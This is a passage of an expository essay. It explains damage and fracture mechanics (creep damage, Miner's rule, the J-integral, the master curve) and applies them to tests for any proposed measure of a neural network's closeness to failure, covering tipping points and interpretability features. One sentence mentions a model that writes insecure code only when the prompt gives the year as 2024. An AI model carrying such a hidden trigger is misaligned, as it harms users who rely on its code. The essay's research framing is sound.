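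### Damage without a single crack

Metal under load at high temperature slowly stretches, a process called creep, and can develop countless tiny cavities long before it has a crack that anyone could measure. In 1958 the Soviet engineer Lazar Kachanov described this damage with one variable, ω, which runs from 0 in undamaged metal to 1 at failure. Golub (1993), in *Constitutive Equations in Nonlinear Damage Mechanics*, explains that the cavities reduce the area that carries the load. The remaining metal is therefore under a higher effective stress:

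effective stress = σ/(1 − ω)

For the rope in the first section, ω is 0.4 when four of the ten strands have broken. The rope breaks at that point because its strands snap at a fixed load. In Kachanov's model, the metal has no such limit and keeps deteriorating until ω reaches 1. The damage grows at the rate

dω/dt = D(σ/(1 − ω))^k

where D and k are again constants that engineers fit to tests. Damage raises the effective stress, which speeds up the damage. Under a constant stress, the equation gives a time to failure of

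t_R = 1/((k + 1)Dσ^k)

and the damage at any earlier time *t* is

ω = 1 − (1 − t/t_R)^(1/(k+1))

With k = 4, ω is only 0.13 halfway through the life, 0.37 at 90 per cent and 0.60 at 99 per cent. Someone who extrapolated the early readings in a straight line would greatly overestimate the time remaining.

An inspector can measure the length of a crack, but nobody can measure ω directly. One might infer it from stiffness, which is proportional to 1 − ω in the simplest version of the theory. But Golub doubts that measurements help much, because it is unclear what ω means physically and how values obtained by different methods relate to each other. He prefers to propose an equation for how ω grows and test whether it predicts failure. On this approach, ω is useful only to the extent that the equation's predictions have passed such tests.

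Rock slopes and glaciers pose the same problem on a larger scale. *A Unified Conceptual Framework for Gravitational Instabilities* (Faillettaz, 2026) treats a slope's internal condition as a hidden state that observers must infer from movement, small earthquakes and water pressure. Slopes often speed up before they collapse, but they can also speed up for other reasons, and some collapse with little warning. Faillettaz concludes that no single observable can serve as a basis for prediction in every case. Alarms based only on an external load, such as rainfall, can go off when a slope holds and fail to go off when internal damage has already weakened it.

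### Why the order of loads matters

Real loads vary, so engineers need a way to add up the damage from different levels. The best-known method is Miner's rule. Miner (1945), in *Cumulative Damage in Fatigue*, proposed that the number of cycles at a given stress, divided by the number that would cause failure at that stress, is the share of the life used up. For two load levels, the part fails when

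n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ = 1

where n is the number of cycles applied at each level and N is the number to failure at that level alone. Miner reported tests on an aluminium alloy that supported the rule.

Suppose a part lasts 10,000 cycles at a high load and 100,000 at a low one. After 5,000 cycles at the high load, it has used half its life and should last another 50,000 at the low load. If the low load comes first, after 50,000 cycles the part should last another 5,000 at the high load. In either order, the fractions of life used at the two loads add up to 1.

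In experiments, the fractions of life used at each load often don't add up to 1 at failure. Manson and Halford (1985), in *Re-examination of Cumulative Fatigue Damage Analysis*, explain that the sum is usually less than 1 when the high load comes first and more than 1 when the low load comes first. They attribute this to damage building up along different curves at different loads. Under a low load, a part has very little damage for most of its life, then the damage increases rapidly towards the end. Under a high load, the damage builds up more evenly.

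They define the damage after a fraction *x* of the life as *x* to the power *q*, where *q* is larger for loads that take longer to cause failure. If *q* is 1 for the high load, it is 10^0.4, or about 2.5, for the low load. Half the high-load life then produces a damage of 0.5. The low load would take 76 per cent of its life to produce the same damage, so the part has 24 per cent of its low-load life left, or about 24,000 cycles instead of the 50,000 that Miner's rule predicts. In the opposite order, half the low-load life produces a damage of only about 0.18, and the part then lasts about 8,200 cycles at the high load instead of the predicted 5,000. The fractions of life add up to 0.74 when the high load comes first and 1.32 when the low load comes first.

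A single number can still track damage here, but it has to be something other than the fraction of life used. The evidence for the improved number comes mainly from tests with two load levels, and Manson and Halford caution that engineers still need to check it against more complicated load histories.

It might seem that any growth law with accelerating damage would account for load order. Golub shows that this is wrong, and Kachanov's equation is a good example. Its right-hand side is a function of stress multiplied by a function of damage. Rearranged, it becomes

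(1 − ω)^k dω = Dσ^k dt

The left side integrates to 1/(k + 1) between ω = 0 and ω = 1, whatever loads the part has carried. Each period at a given stress adds Dσ^k times its duration to the right side, so the order of the periods doesn't matter. Dividing by 1/(k + 1) gives Miner's rule again, with times in place of cycles. The Paris law has the same structure, so it also gives Miner's rule for a crack that grows between two fixed lengths.

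According to Golub, the rule fails for the great majority of materials and loading conditions, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. The direction of the error depends on the kind of damage. When a high stress follows a low one, the fractions add up to more than 1 in fatigue, but to less than 1 under the steady loads that cause creep.

To remedy this, Golub lets an exponent in the growth equation depend on the stress, so that the damage curves for different loads have different shapes. *A continuous damage model based on stepwise-stress creep rupture tests* adds to Kachanov's equation a term that depends on how fast the stress changes. Setting this term requires tests in which the stress changes partway through, because tests at constant stress contain no information about load order.

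How fast an individual crack grows also depends on its load history. A single unusually high load leaves a large plastic zone at the crack tip. When the load drops, the surrounding metal squeezes this zone, which slows the crack until it has grown through the affected region. Two cracks with the same length and the same ΔK can therefore grow at different rates if one was recently overloaded. ΔK is then not enough to predict the growth rate, and engineers have to add a variable for the plastic zone left by the overload.

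### Short cracks

Short cracks grow below the Paris law threshold that engineers measure on long cracks, and above it they can grow faster than the law predicts. For example, a crack in the plate with a half-length below about 0.35 millimetres may grow even though a threshold of 5 MPa√m implies that it should be harmless.

One reason is that a short crack is not much larger than the material's grains. A crack with a half-length of 0.1 millimetres spans only about ten grains of 0.02 millimetres, so the orientation of a single grain can speed it up or stop it. Another reason is that the faces of a long crack are rough and stretched, so they touch before the load has dropped to zero. This contact protects the tip during part of each cycle. A short crack has little surface behind its tip, so it gets less protection.

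Engineers can allow for the contact by counting only the part of the cycle during which the crack is open. A simpler correction adds a fixed length to every crack before calculating ΔK. Engineers choose this length so that the formula gives the fatigue strength of uncracked metal as the real crack length approaches zero. If uncracked steel withstands a stress range of 300 megapascals indefinitely and the threshold is 5 MPa√m, the added length is about 0.09 millimetres. It raises ΔK by 37 per cent for a crack with a half-length of 0.1 millimetres, but by only 0.4 per cent for one of 10 millimetres. The correction is a way of joining two sets of measurements, and the added length does not exist in the metal.

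### Yielding on a large scale

K also stops working when the plastic zone is too large relative to the specimen. Suo's tough steel, for example, would need a test specimen with 66 centimetres of uncracked metal. In smaller pieces, yielding spreads so far that K no longer determines the stress anywhere.

In 1968 the American engineer James Rice published a replacement, the J-integral. Draw a loop through the metal around the crack tip, from one face of the crack to the other, and calculate along it

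J = ∫(W dy − t·(∂u/∂x) ds)

where W is the energy per unit volume that has gone into deforming the metal, *t* is the force per unit area acting across the loop, *u* is the displacement, *s* is the distance along the loop, and *x* points in the direction of the crack. Every such loop gives the same J, because the intact, uniform metal between any two loops contributes nothing. An analyst can therefore choose a loop far from the tip, where the calculation is more reliable, and still learn about the conditions close to it.

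In an elastic body, J equals Irwin's energy release rate G, so it gives the same results as K for problems that K already handled. In a body that has yielded, J sets the strength of the stress field near the crack tip, much as K does in an elastic one. The toughness of Suo's steel, 180 MPa√m, corresponds to a J of about 140,000 joules per square metre. A traditional size rule for J tests requires an uncracked width of 25 times J divided by the yield strength. For this steel, that is about 10 millimetres, compared with 66 centimetres for a K test.

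The theory behind J treats yielding metal like a spring that doesn't stretch in proportion to the load but returns along the same curve when unloaded. Real metal behaves like this only while the load keeps increasing. If the load drops, or the crack grows far enough to unload the metal behind its tip, J may differ from one loop to another and no longer be a reliable measure of conditions at the tip.

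### When one value of toughness is not enough

Two cracks can have the same J and still behave differently. The metal ahead of a deep crack in a thick bending specimen can't easily contract sideways or flow away, an effect engineers call constraint, so high stress builds up there. The metal flows more freely ahead of a shallow crack or in a plate under tension, so the peak stress is lower and the crack may need a larger J to spread.

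When the plastic zone is small, engineers can correct the standard method by including the uniform stress parallel to the crack, now called the T-stress. Irwin identified this stress, but the standard method ignores it. In a wide plate under simple tension, the T-stress is the negative of the applied stress. The plate at 150 megapascals therefore has a T-stress of −150 megapascals, which slightly lowers the stress that opens the crack. When yielding is more extensive, engineers instead use a parameter called Q, which is the difference between the actual stress ahead of the tip and a high-constraint reference value, divided by the yield strength. If Q is −0.5, the stress is lower than the reference by half the yield strength.

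Either repair makes toughness a function of a second variable. Laboratories usually test deep cracks in thick specimens, which give low toughness values, so ignoring constraint normally makes an assessment cautious. It is dangerous to measure toughness on a low-constraint specimen and apply the value to a high-constraint structure.

In metals whose toughness rises as a crack grows, the crack may extend a little and then stop until the load increases. It keeps growing without a further increase in load only if the driving force equals the resistance and rises faster with crack length than the resistance does.

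In the wide plate, G is proportional to the crack length *a*, so it rises with *a* at the rate G/*a*. At the same G, this rate is lower for a long crack than for a short one, so the long crack can grow further and reach a higher resistance before it becomes unstable. The value of K at final failure therefore depends on the crack's starting length as well as on the steel.

### Weak spots and scatter

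Because cleavage can start at a single weak spot, even identical specimens of a steel that fails this way give different values of toughness.

A short calculation shows how the chance of failure should depend on K. The radius of the plastic zone is proportional to K², so its cross-sectional area is proportional to K⁴. Multiplying by the thickness B gives a volume proportional to BK⁴. If the weak spots are scattered at random, the probability that this volume contains none falls exponentially as the volume grows. A standard treatment called the master curve adds a minimum toughness of 20 MPa√m, below which no fracture occurs, and gives the probability of failure as

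P = 1 − exp[−(B/B₀)((K − 20)/(K₀ − 20))⁴]

where B₀ is a reference thickness of 25 millimetres and K₀ is a constant for the steel at a given temperature. This is a Weibull distribution, a formula that statisticians use for systems that fail at their weakest point.

Suppose half of a batch of 25-millimetre specimens break before K reaches 100 MPa√m. The formula predicts that 5 per cent will break below about 62, and another 5 per cent will survive beyond 135. Critical crack length depends on the square of toughness, so it differs nearly fivefold between those two values. In plates 100 millimetres thick, which have longer crack fronts, the median falls from 100 to about 77. The master curve also describes how the median rises with temperature. An engineer who uses it has to decide what probability of fracture is acceptable, because the steel has no single critical value.

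### Two ratios on one diagram

A full J calculation for every flaw in a power station or an oil platform would take a lot of work. R6, the British nuclear industry's assessment procedure, and BS 7910 therefore use a failure assessment diagram. Its vertical axis is the fracture ratio and its horizontal axis is the overload ratio, here measured against the load at which the remaining section would yield. An engineer plots the flaw as a point. If the point lies inside a boundary curve, the flaw is acceptable. One widely used version of the curve is

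K_r = (1 − 0.14L_r²)(0.3 + 0.7exp(−0.65L_r⁶))

where K_r is the highest permitted fracture ratio and L_r is the overload ratio. At low loads, K_r is close to 1, so the rule is almost the same as comparing K with toughness. As the section approaches general yielding, K underestimates the true driving force, and the permitted ratio drops to 0.57 at L_r = 1. A separate limit on L_r, somewhat above 1 for most steels, guards against plastic collapse.

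The plate with a crack of 20-millimetre half-length, loaded to 150 megapascals, has a fracture ratio of 0.75. If the plate is a metre wide, its overload ratio is about 0.31, and at that value the curve limits the fracture ratio to about 0.99. The load could rise by 30 per cent before the point reached the curve, compared with 33 per cent using K alone, so the overload ratio makes very little difference here.

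The diagram is more useful at higher stresses. At 300 megapascals, K alone gives a critical half-length of about 8.8 millimetres, which was rejected in the previous section because the crack fails the size rule. The diagram reduces this to about 7.6 millimetres. At 400 megapascals, it reduces the critical half-length from 5.0 to 3.2 millimetres, so an engineer who relied on K alone would accept cracks more than 50% longer than the diagram allows.

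The number of variables an engineer needs therefore depends on the regime. K and toughness are enough for the plate at 150 megapascals, but at 400 the overload ratio matters too. An engineer may need a measure of constraint for a shallow crack, and needs a probability distribution for a cold steel that fails by cleavage. The formula for K does not show when a part has moved from one regime to another. Engineers found the limits by testing specimens with different sizes, shapes and loading histories, in which the same value of K or J did not always give the same result. Testing is still part of the method, and the FAA advises aircraft manufacturers to run their own tests of crack growth and of the strength that remains in cracked parts.

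## Tests for any number said to measure closeness to failure

Researchers who propose a number like K for a neural network can test it much as engineers tested K. The engineering practice comes down to seven tests:

1. Named failure and load. The proposer states both. For the plate, they are a spreading crack and a stress in megapascals. To check that the definitions are clear enough, two people can go through the same trials separately and see whether they agree on which ones failed and under how much load.
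2. Sufficiency, which engineers call similitude. Researchers collect systems that match on the number but differ as much as possible in other ways, load them equally and compare how often they fail.
3. Transfer. Researchers fit the relation between the number and failure on one set of systems, then use it unchanged on systems of a different size, shape or origin. The deciding measurement is the prediction error on the new systems.
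4. Independent critical value. A threshold that someone picks after seeing which cases failed can fit those cases by luck. Laboratories avoid this by measuring toughness on spare specimens. For a network, researchers should fix the threshold on separate systems, then count the missed failures and false alarms on new ones.
5. Useful lead time. Researchers record how long before failure the number crosses its warning level, and compare that with the time people need to respond.
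6. Growth law. Researchers use the present value and the expected load to predict a later value, then measure it and compare.
7. Range of validity. The proposer states conditions that a user can check before any failure, like ASTM's minimum width for the metal ahead of a crack. Researchers then try the number inside and outside those conditions. Its errors should stay small inside them.

Five of the tests are essential. The other two, lead time and a growth law, are useful but optional, because an engineer needs them to schedule inspections but not to judge whether a plate will hold today.

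The critical value has to transfer between systems, even though a developer can copy a network exactly and push the copy to failure, which nobody can do with a steel plate. A developer who can do this at low cost under every load of interest doesn't need the number. The number is useful when such trials are too expensive or dangerous, or when nobody can reproduce the load in advance. In those cases the critical value has to come from other systems.

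Sufficiency can be approximate. Steels that fail by cleavage give scattered toughness values, but engineers still use those values with a wide enough safety margin.

### When one number can replace many details

Each value of a damage parameter covers a huge number of microscopic arrangements. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, describes coarse-graining as this kind of many-to-one map, which is useful if the coarse description still predicts well without most of the detail. Temperature, the standard example, replaces the speeds of all the particles in a gas with one average, which fluctuates by a fraction of about 1/√N for N particles. The fluctuation is 10 per cent for 100 particles and 0.001 per cent for ten billion, so temperature describes a room full of air well but a tiny cluster of atoms poorly.

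Markov chains are simple enough that we can work out exactly when a many-to-one map preserves their predictions. A Markov chain moves at random between a fixed set of states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. Lumping is a many-to-one map that merges some of these states. According to *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024), lumping typically destroys the Markov property, so the next move depends on the past as well as on the current merged state.

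The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact condition for avoiding this. For any two groups of states, every state in one group must have the same total probability of moving into the other. The same must hold for staying within a group. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates the condition with Kemeny and Snell's weather in the Land of Oz:

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Sun tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
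|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" satisfies the condition, because the probability of more bad weather is 3/4 after either rain (1/2 + 1/4) or snow (1/4 + 1/2). Someone who records only "bad" and "sunny" can therefore forecast sunshine as well as someone who records rain and snow separately. Merging sun and snow doesn't satisfy the condition, because the probability of staying in that group is 1/2 after sun and 3/4 after snow.

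Suppose a machine part can be sound, cracked or broken. Each month, a sound part has a 10 per cent chance of cracking and a cracked part has a 20 per cent chance of breaking. An inspector who can't see cracks records both as "working". The condition fails because a sound part can't break next month, while a cracked one has a 20 per cent chance of breaking. For a part that starts sound and is still working, the risk of breaking is zero in the first month, 2 per cent in the second and about 3.5 per cent in the third, and it climbs towards 10 per cent. A passing test score can hide differences in risk in the same way.

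The lumping condition covers both sufficiency and the growth law. Predicting whether a system will fail at the next step only requires the merged state to determine the probability of moving into failure. Predicting how damage will develop also requires it to determine the probability of moving to every other level of damage. K can be enough to predict fracture but not growth. After an overload, for example, the usual formula gives the wrong growth rate.

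Checking a proposed grouping is much easier than finding one. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) points out that the number of possible groupings grows very quickly as states are added, and that a chain can have several valid ones. Three states allow 5 groupings and ten allow 115,975, so it is not feasible to find a good coarse description of a large network by trying them all.

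Real systems rarely satisfy the condition exactly, but separation of scales can make it nearly true. Suppose the machine part could heal, and typically switched between sound and cracked thousands of times before breaking. Its state at the start of the month would hardly matter, because its risk of breaking would settle at an average over the two states. "Working" would then describe it well enough. The fast changes average out over time, much as differences between grains average out along a crack front.

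### Why the middle scale has its own variables

In *Steel and bone*, the philosophers Batterman and Green argue that intermediate descriptions are more than a convenience for people who lack the details. They distinguish three lengths in steel: the spacing of the atoms, the size of the microstructure, and the size of the region that an engineer treats as a single point when calculating how a beam bends. Each length must be much larger than the one before, so that the region contains a typical mixture of grains and flaws and a few averaged properties can describe it.

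Batterman and Green say that a model of the atomic lattice alone would give the wrong stiffness, because voids, cracks and grain boundaries don't appear at that scale. Stiffness is a weak example for steel because it differs little between steels with very different microstructures. Toughness supports their argument better, because heat treatment can change it greatly without changing the steel's overall composition.

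They are on firmer ground when they warn against simple averages. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, give the example of a material with alternating layers of a heat conductor and an insulator. Let φ be each component's share of the volume and α its diffusivity, a measure of how quickly heat spreads through it. Along the layers, the diffusivity of the whole is

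φ₁α₁ + φ₂α₂

and across them it is

1/(φ₁/α₁ + φ₂/α₂)

If the layers are equally thick and their diffusivities are 1 and 100, heat spreads along them with a diffusivity of 50.5 and across them with one of about 2. The proportions are the same in both directions, so the 25-fold difference comes from the arrangement of the layers, which exists only at the middle scale.

Bone is a similar example that involves failure. Doctors measure bone density, but Batterman and Green report that much of the rise in fracture risk with age is independent of it. The inside of a bone is a network of thin struts, and a more open network would probably break more easily even at the same density. Density alone is therefore not enough to predict fracture. They also cite a model that predicts bone's stiffness from the proportions of its microscopic constituents, so a variable can be enough to predict stiffness but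 not fracture.

An engineer has to know which variables to measure, even if, as someone who favours bottom-up explanations may argue, the atoms explain why the middle-scale variables work.

Batterman and Woodward apply the same approach to networks that classify images. They compare pixels to atoms and a label such as "cat" to a bulk property like viscosity, and argue that the network finds correlations among many pixels at once. Their account of why networks succeed on new images suggests where middle-scale structure might lie, but it doesn't provide a number for closeness to failure.

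### Many parameters, few that matter

Work on other complicated models suggests that a short description of a neural network may be possible despite its many weights. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) measured how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. They used the Fisher information matrix, whose eigenvectors are combinations of parameters and whose eigenvalues measure how sensitive the predictions are to each combination. In models from several fields, including a neural network, a few "stiff" combinations had most of the effect on predictions. The eigenvalues of the others fell off roughly geometrically, spanning a factor of ten billion or more. Because the effect scales with the square root of the eigenvalue, a combination with an eigenvalue ten billion times smaller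 has about 100,000 times less effect.

In one of their models, particles start at one point on a line, and at each step they stay put or hop up to three sites to either side. Seven parameters set the probabilities of the seven moves. All seven matter equally after one step, but after many steps the total number of particles, their average drift and how fast they spread out matter far more than anything else.

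The central limit theorem explains most of this. A particle's position is the sum of many independent hops, so after many steps its distribution depends almost entirely on the mean and variance of a hop. If all seven moves are equally likely, the variance is 4. It is also 4 if particles never move exactly two sites and the other five moves are equally likely. After one step, the two groups are easy to tell apart because only the first has particles two sites from the start. After 100 steps, both form nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 sites.

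Machta and colleagues found a similar hierarchy in a model of a magnet, but only when they observed widely spaced sites. Physicists can derive that result by renormalisation, a method that some researchers hope to extend to networks. In both models, how many parameters matter depends on how coarsely one observes the system. A compact measure is therefore more likely to work for failures that affect a network's average behaviour. Some failures depend on one detail of a prompt, as when a model writes insecure code only if the prompt gives the year as 2024. Such a failure is more like an observation after a single step, and the stiff combinations may not capture it at all.

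Training can also make a network's internal representation less dependent on the network's settings. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) studied networks with 500 fixed random units and a trained layer that compresses their activity into ten numbers. They varied five settings of each network and measured how much information about those settings remained in the trained representation. Their scale runs from 0, for as much information as in the activity of the fixed units, to 1, for no detectable information. Training raised the score from about 0.78 to 0.96.

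However, the similarity score also rose to about 0.85 when Rajpal and Goodman trained the networks on scrambled or mismatched targets. Similar representations are therefore weak evidence that networks have learned the same thing, let alone that they will fail in the same way. A growth law also requires a summary whose current values predict its later ones. Rajpal and Goodman's measure of this improved only when the targets were correct, about 30 epochs (passes through the training data) after the similarity score rose.

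A damage parameter should be judged by how well it predicts failures outright, rather than by the share of its available information that a simple model captures. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) describes a model neuron with two branches of three inputs each, where a branch has an effect only if all three of its inputs are active. A simple linear model captured 55 per cent of the available information about the output when it used the six inputs, 81 per cent when it used one variable for each branch, and 99 per cent when it used a single variable for the whole cell. The share rose even though the total fell, because coarse-graining can never add information about the output and here it removed some.

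### Two systems with the same worst case

The smallest sudden disturbance that could overload a line, which engineers often use to measure a power grid's stability, fails the sufficiency test. Limkumnerd (2026), in *Same worst case, different risk*, simulated two versions of a standard 10-generator test grid that differed in how strongly the generators' swings were damped. After a change of about 1 per cent in the line ratings, this threshold was 28 kilojoules in both grids. Yet random disturbances of 100 to 250 kilojoules were 1.5 to 1.9 times as likely to overload a line in the weakly damped grid. At 220 kilojoules, the probability was 50 per cent in that grid and 33 per cent in the other.

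The worst disturbance overloads a line about 0.2 seconds after it hits, during the generators' first swing, when damping has had little time to act. Other disturbances cause harm in later swings, which strong damping suppresses. The worst-case threshold depends on only one direction of disturbance.

Averaging over directions largely fixes the measure for these grids. Limkumnerd used the grid's response to small disturbances to calculate how effectively each direction pushes it towards an overload, then took the mean. When the damping or inertia changed but the worst case did not, the change in this mean predicted the new failure probabilities to within 0.014. No theorem guarantees that the mean will work beyond these grids, and it can rank two systems wrongly.

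Limkumnerd also built two small networks of 12 interacting variables. Network A amplifies a disturbance along one chain of variables, and network B along three weaker chains. The linear calculation gives both exactly the same worst case and almost the same failure probabilities at every size of disturbance. With strong nonlinear effects, B was up to 22 percentage points more likely to fail than A. Other networks with exactly the same linear response as B had average failure probabilities from 0.43 to 0.73, so even the complete linear response was not enough to predict the probability of failure.

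A number said to measure closeness to failure should come with a range of validity that a user can check. In full simulations of the power grids, the failure threshold was within 6 per cent of the linear prediction for about 90 per cent of directions. Running a few such simulations on another system would show whether the linear calculation is safe to use there.

The right number also depends on the named load. The worst-case threshold is appropriate when an adversary chooses the disturbance, but it is a poor measure when disturbances arrive at random. Attackers and ordinary users both use language models, and a number that measures the risk from one group may not measure the risk from the other.

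### Slow recovery before a tipping point

The variables so far apply to particular kinds of system. The speed at which a system recovers from small disturbances is a much more general candidate. Ecologists and climate scientists use it to look for tipping points, where a small change in conditions causes a large and often irreversible change in the system. Recovery slows as a system approaches some tipping points, which is called critical slowing down.

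A simple linear model shows what an observer should see. Let *x* be the system's distance from its resting state. In each time step, the system keeps a fraction φ of that distance and receives a random shock:

next x = φx + shock

Recovery is fast if φ is near 0 and slow if it is near 1. Square both sides and take the average. The shock is independent of *x*, so the cross term averages to zero. Once the fluctuations have settled, the variance V is the same from one step to the next, which gives

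V = φ²V + s², so V = s²/(1 − φ²)

where s² is the variance of the shocks. Multiplying the original equation by *x* and averaging shows that the covariance between successive values is φV. Their correlation, called the autocorrelation, is therefore φ. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3s² to 5.3s². Slower recovery thus produces larger and longer-lasting fluctuations.

To connect this with a tipping point, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, use the equation

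dx/dt = −(x² + λ) + noise

where λ is negative and slowly rises towards zero. The system rests at x = √|λ|. The slope of the right-hand side there gives a recovery rate of α = 2√|λ|, and the variance is σ²/(4√|λ|), where σ is the strength of the noise. When λ reaches zero, the recovery rate is also zero, and the resting state disappears.

The recovery rate does well on several of the seven tests. Its critical value is zero for every tipping point of this type, so nobody has to measure that value on specimens. It also has a growth law if λ rises steadily, because its square, α², then falls in a straight line. If the recovery rate drops from 0.10 to 0.08 per day over a year, its square drops from 0.0100 to 0.0064 and, at that pace, will reach zero in another 1.8 years.

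Variance is a worse measure because noisier surroundings raise it even if the system is no closer to tipping. It also rises late, having only doubled by the time |λ| has fallen to a quarter of its starting value.

The method assumes that the noise fluctuates much faster than the system recovers, and that conditions change much more slowly than it recovers. The second assumption must eventually fail near the tipping point, however slowly conditions change, because the recovery time grows without limit there.

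Measuring the wrong variable can hide the signal until the system is close to tipping. Suppose an alarm goes off when the measured variance has risen by 50 per cent. An observer who measures *x* directly gets the alarm with 44 per cent of the original distance in λ still to go. If the measurement also picks up a stable, unrelated fluctuation with nine times the initial variance of *x*, the variance of *x* must grow sixfold to set off the alarm, and by then less than 3 per cent of the distance remains. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that an observer who ignores the extra fluctuation will think the system is further from tipping than it is. In a system with inertia, the variance of the position rises as tipping approaches, but the variance of the velocity doesn't change.

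Random shocks can also tip a system while its resting state is still stable. The system is like a ball in a valley, with a ridge between it and a deeper valley. A run of shocks in the same direction can carry the ball over the ridge even if the landscape never changes, so there is no trend to detect beforehand. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's equation, the height of the ridge is (4/3)|λ|^(3/2). Reducing |λ| to a quarter of its value lowers the ridge to an eighth of its height but only doubles the variance, so the risk of escape can grow much faster than the variance that serves as the warning signal.

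A change in conditions can also be too fast for the system to follow. Fix λ at −1 and slide the whole landscape along at a speed *r*. With *y* as the system's position relative to the moving landscape, the equation without noise becomes

dy/dt = 1 − y² − r

The right-hand side can be zero only if *r* is at most 1. At a speed of 0.9, the system lags behind but settles at a new position. At 1.1, it keeps falling further behind until it tips. Stopping the landscape at any moment and measuring the recovery rate at the resting state would give 2 at either speed, because that measurement doesn't include how fast the landscape is changing.

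Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, list further mechanisms, such as a single large shock, and expect most real cases to combine several. They also note that many warning methods need longer and better records than ecologists have. Developers can record far more about a neural network, but they still have to choose the right variable. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen caution that the absence of a warning signal is not evidence that a system is far from tipping. A rising signal may still justify an investigation.

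Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, trained a neural network on about a million simulated tasks to estimate a system's relative distance to criticality, which runs from 1 in a stable regime to 0 at the tipping point. Across 14 systems from climate science, engineering and biology, the network detected transitions earlier and more accurately than the classical signals, variance and autocorrelation. It also worked on kinds of tipping that were not in its training data, which is good evidence of transfer.

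Sevinchan and colleagues' distance has a clear meaning only when a slow change in conditions removes the resting state. For other kinds of tipping, the output is better treated as a risk score. They judged the predictions mainly with ROC curves, which compare missed transitions with false alarms at every threshold. Using the score on a new system still requires choosing one threshold in advance and measuring how often the score is wrong at that threshold.

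## What features and circuits describe, and what they leave out

Features and circuits give the most detailed account available of how a language model reaches an answer, so they are a natural place to look for a number that would pass the seven tests. In March 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published two papers in which researchers traced the steps behind individual answers, then changed the answers by altering a step. Their method can predict how such a change will affect one answer, but a damage parameter has to do more.

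### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its activations are a pair of numbers, and three features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

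(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2)

If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 2, the activations are (2, 0). We can recover the feature strengths by taking the dot product of the activations with each direction and replacing negative results with zero. This gives 2, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both present with a strength of 1, the activations are (½, √3/2). The same calculation gives ½, ½ and 0, so the features are right but their strengths are half the true values. Two neurons can therefore represent three features fairly well, as long as the features rarely occur together.

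A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions in a large record of a model's activations. Its first half, the encoder, converts the activations *x* into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. In a simple version, where every direction has a length of 1, training minimises

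|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and researchers choose its weight, λ. The autoencoder therefore learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few features. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary and label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

### Tracing one answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders, which are related to autoencoders. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of one of the model's processing steps from its input, so its features can replace part of the calculation.

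To trace an answer, the researchers run the prompt and record which transcoder features are active. They hold the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, at their values for that prompt. They also add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's. The substitute now gives exactly the same answer as the model, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

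contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting the two

A later feature's input is the sum of the contributions from earlier features. If two earlier features have activations of 3 and 2, and weights of 0.5 and −0.25, they contribute 1.5 and −0.5, so the later feature receives an input of 1. Without the first feature, the later one would receive −0.5 and stay inactive.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are features and whose lines are the contributions between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. A pruning program typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. Researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

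Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for the word "capital" then activated features that made "Austin" more likely. The Dallas features also had a direct connection to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

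The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by altering activations in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

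### What the graph predicts

An attribution graph predicts how changing particular features will change a given answer. Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions on many pairs of features. They found a rank correlation of 0.72 between an earlier feature's influence on a later one in the graph and the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the real model.

The predictions are most accurate close to the intervention. One layer later, the predicted and actual changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Accuracy falls over later layers, more for the size of a change than for its direction. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the method fixes the activations before a chosen layer. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final answer, such as the switch to Sacramento.

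An engineer could similarly trace how a lorry's weight passes from a bridge's deck through its beams to the piers, and predict where the force would go if someone removed a beam. To work out the heaviest lorry the bridge can carry, the engineer would also need to know how strong the beams are.

### Why a list of features is not a damage parameter

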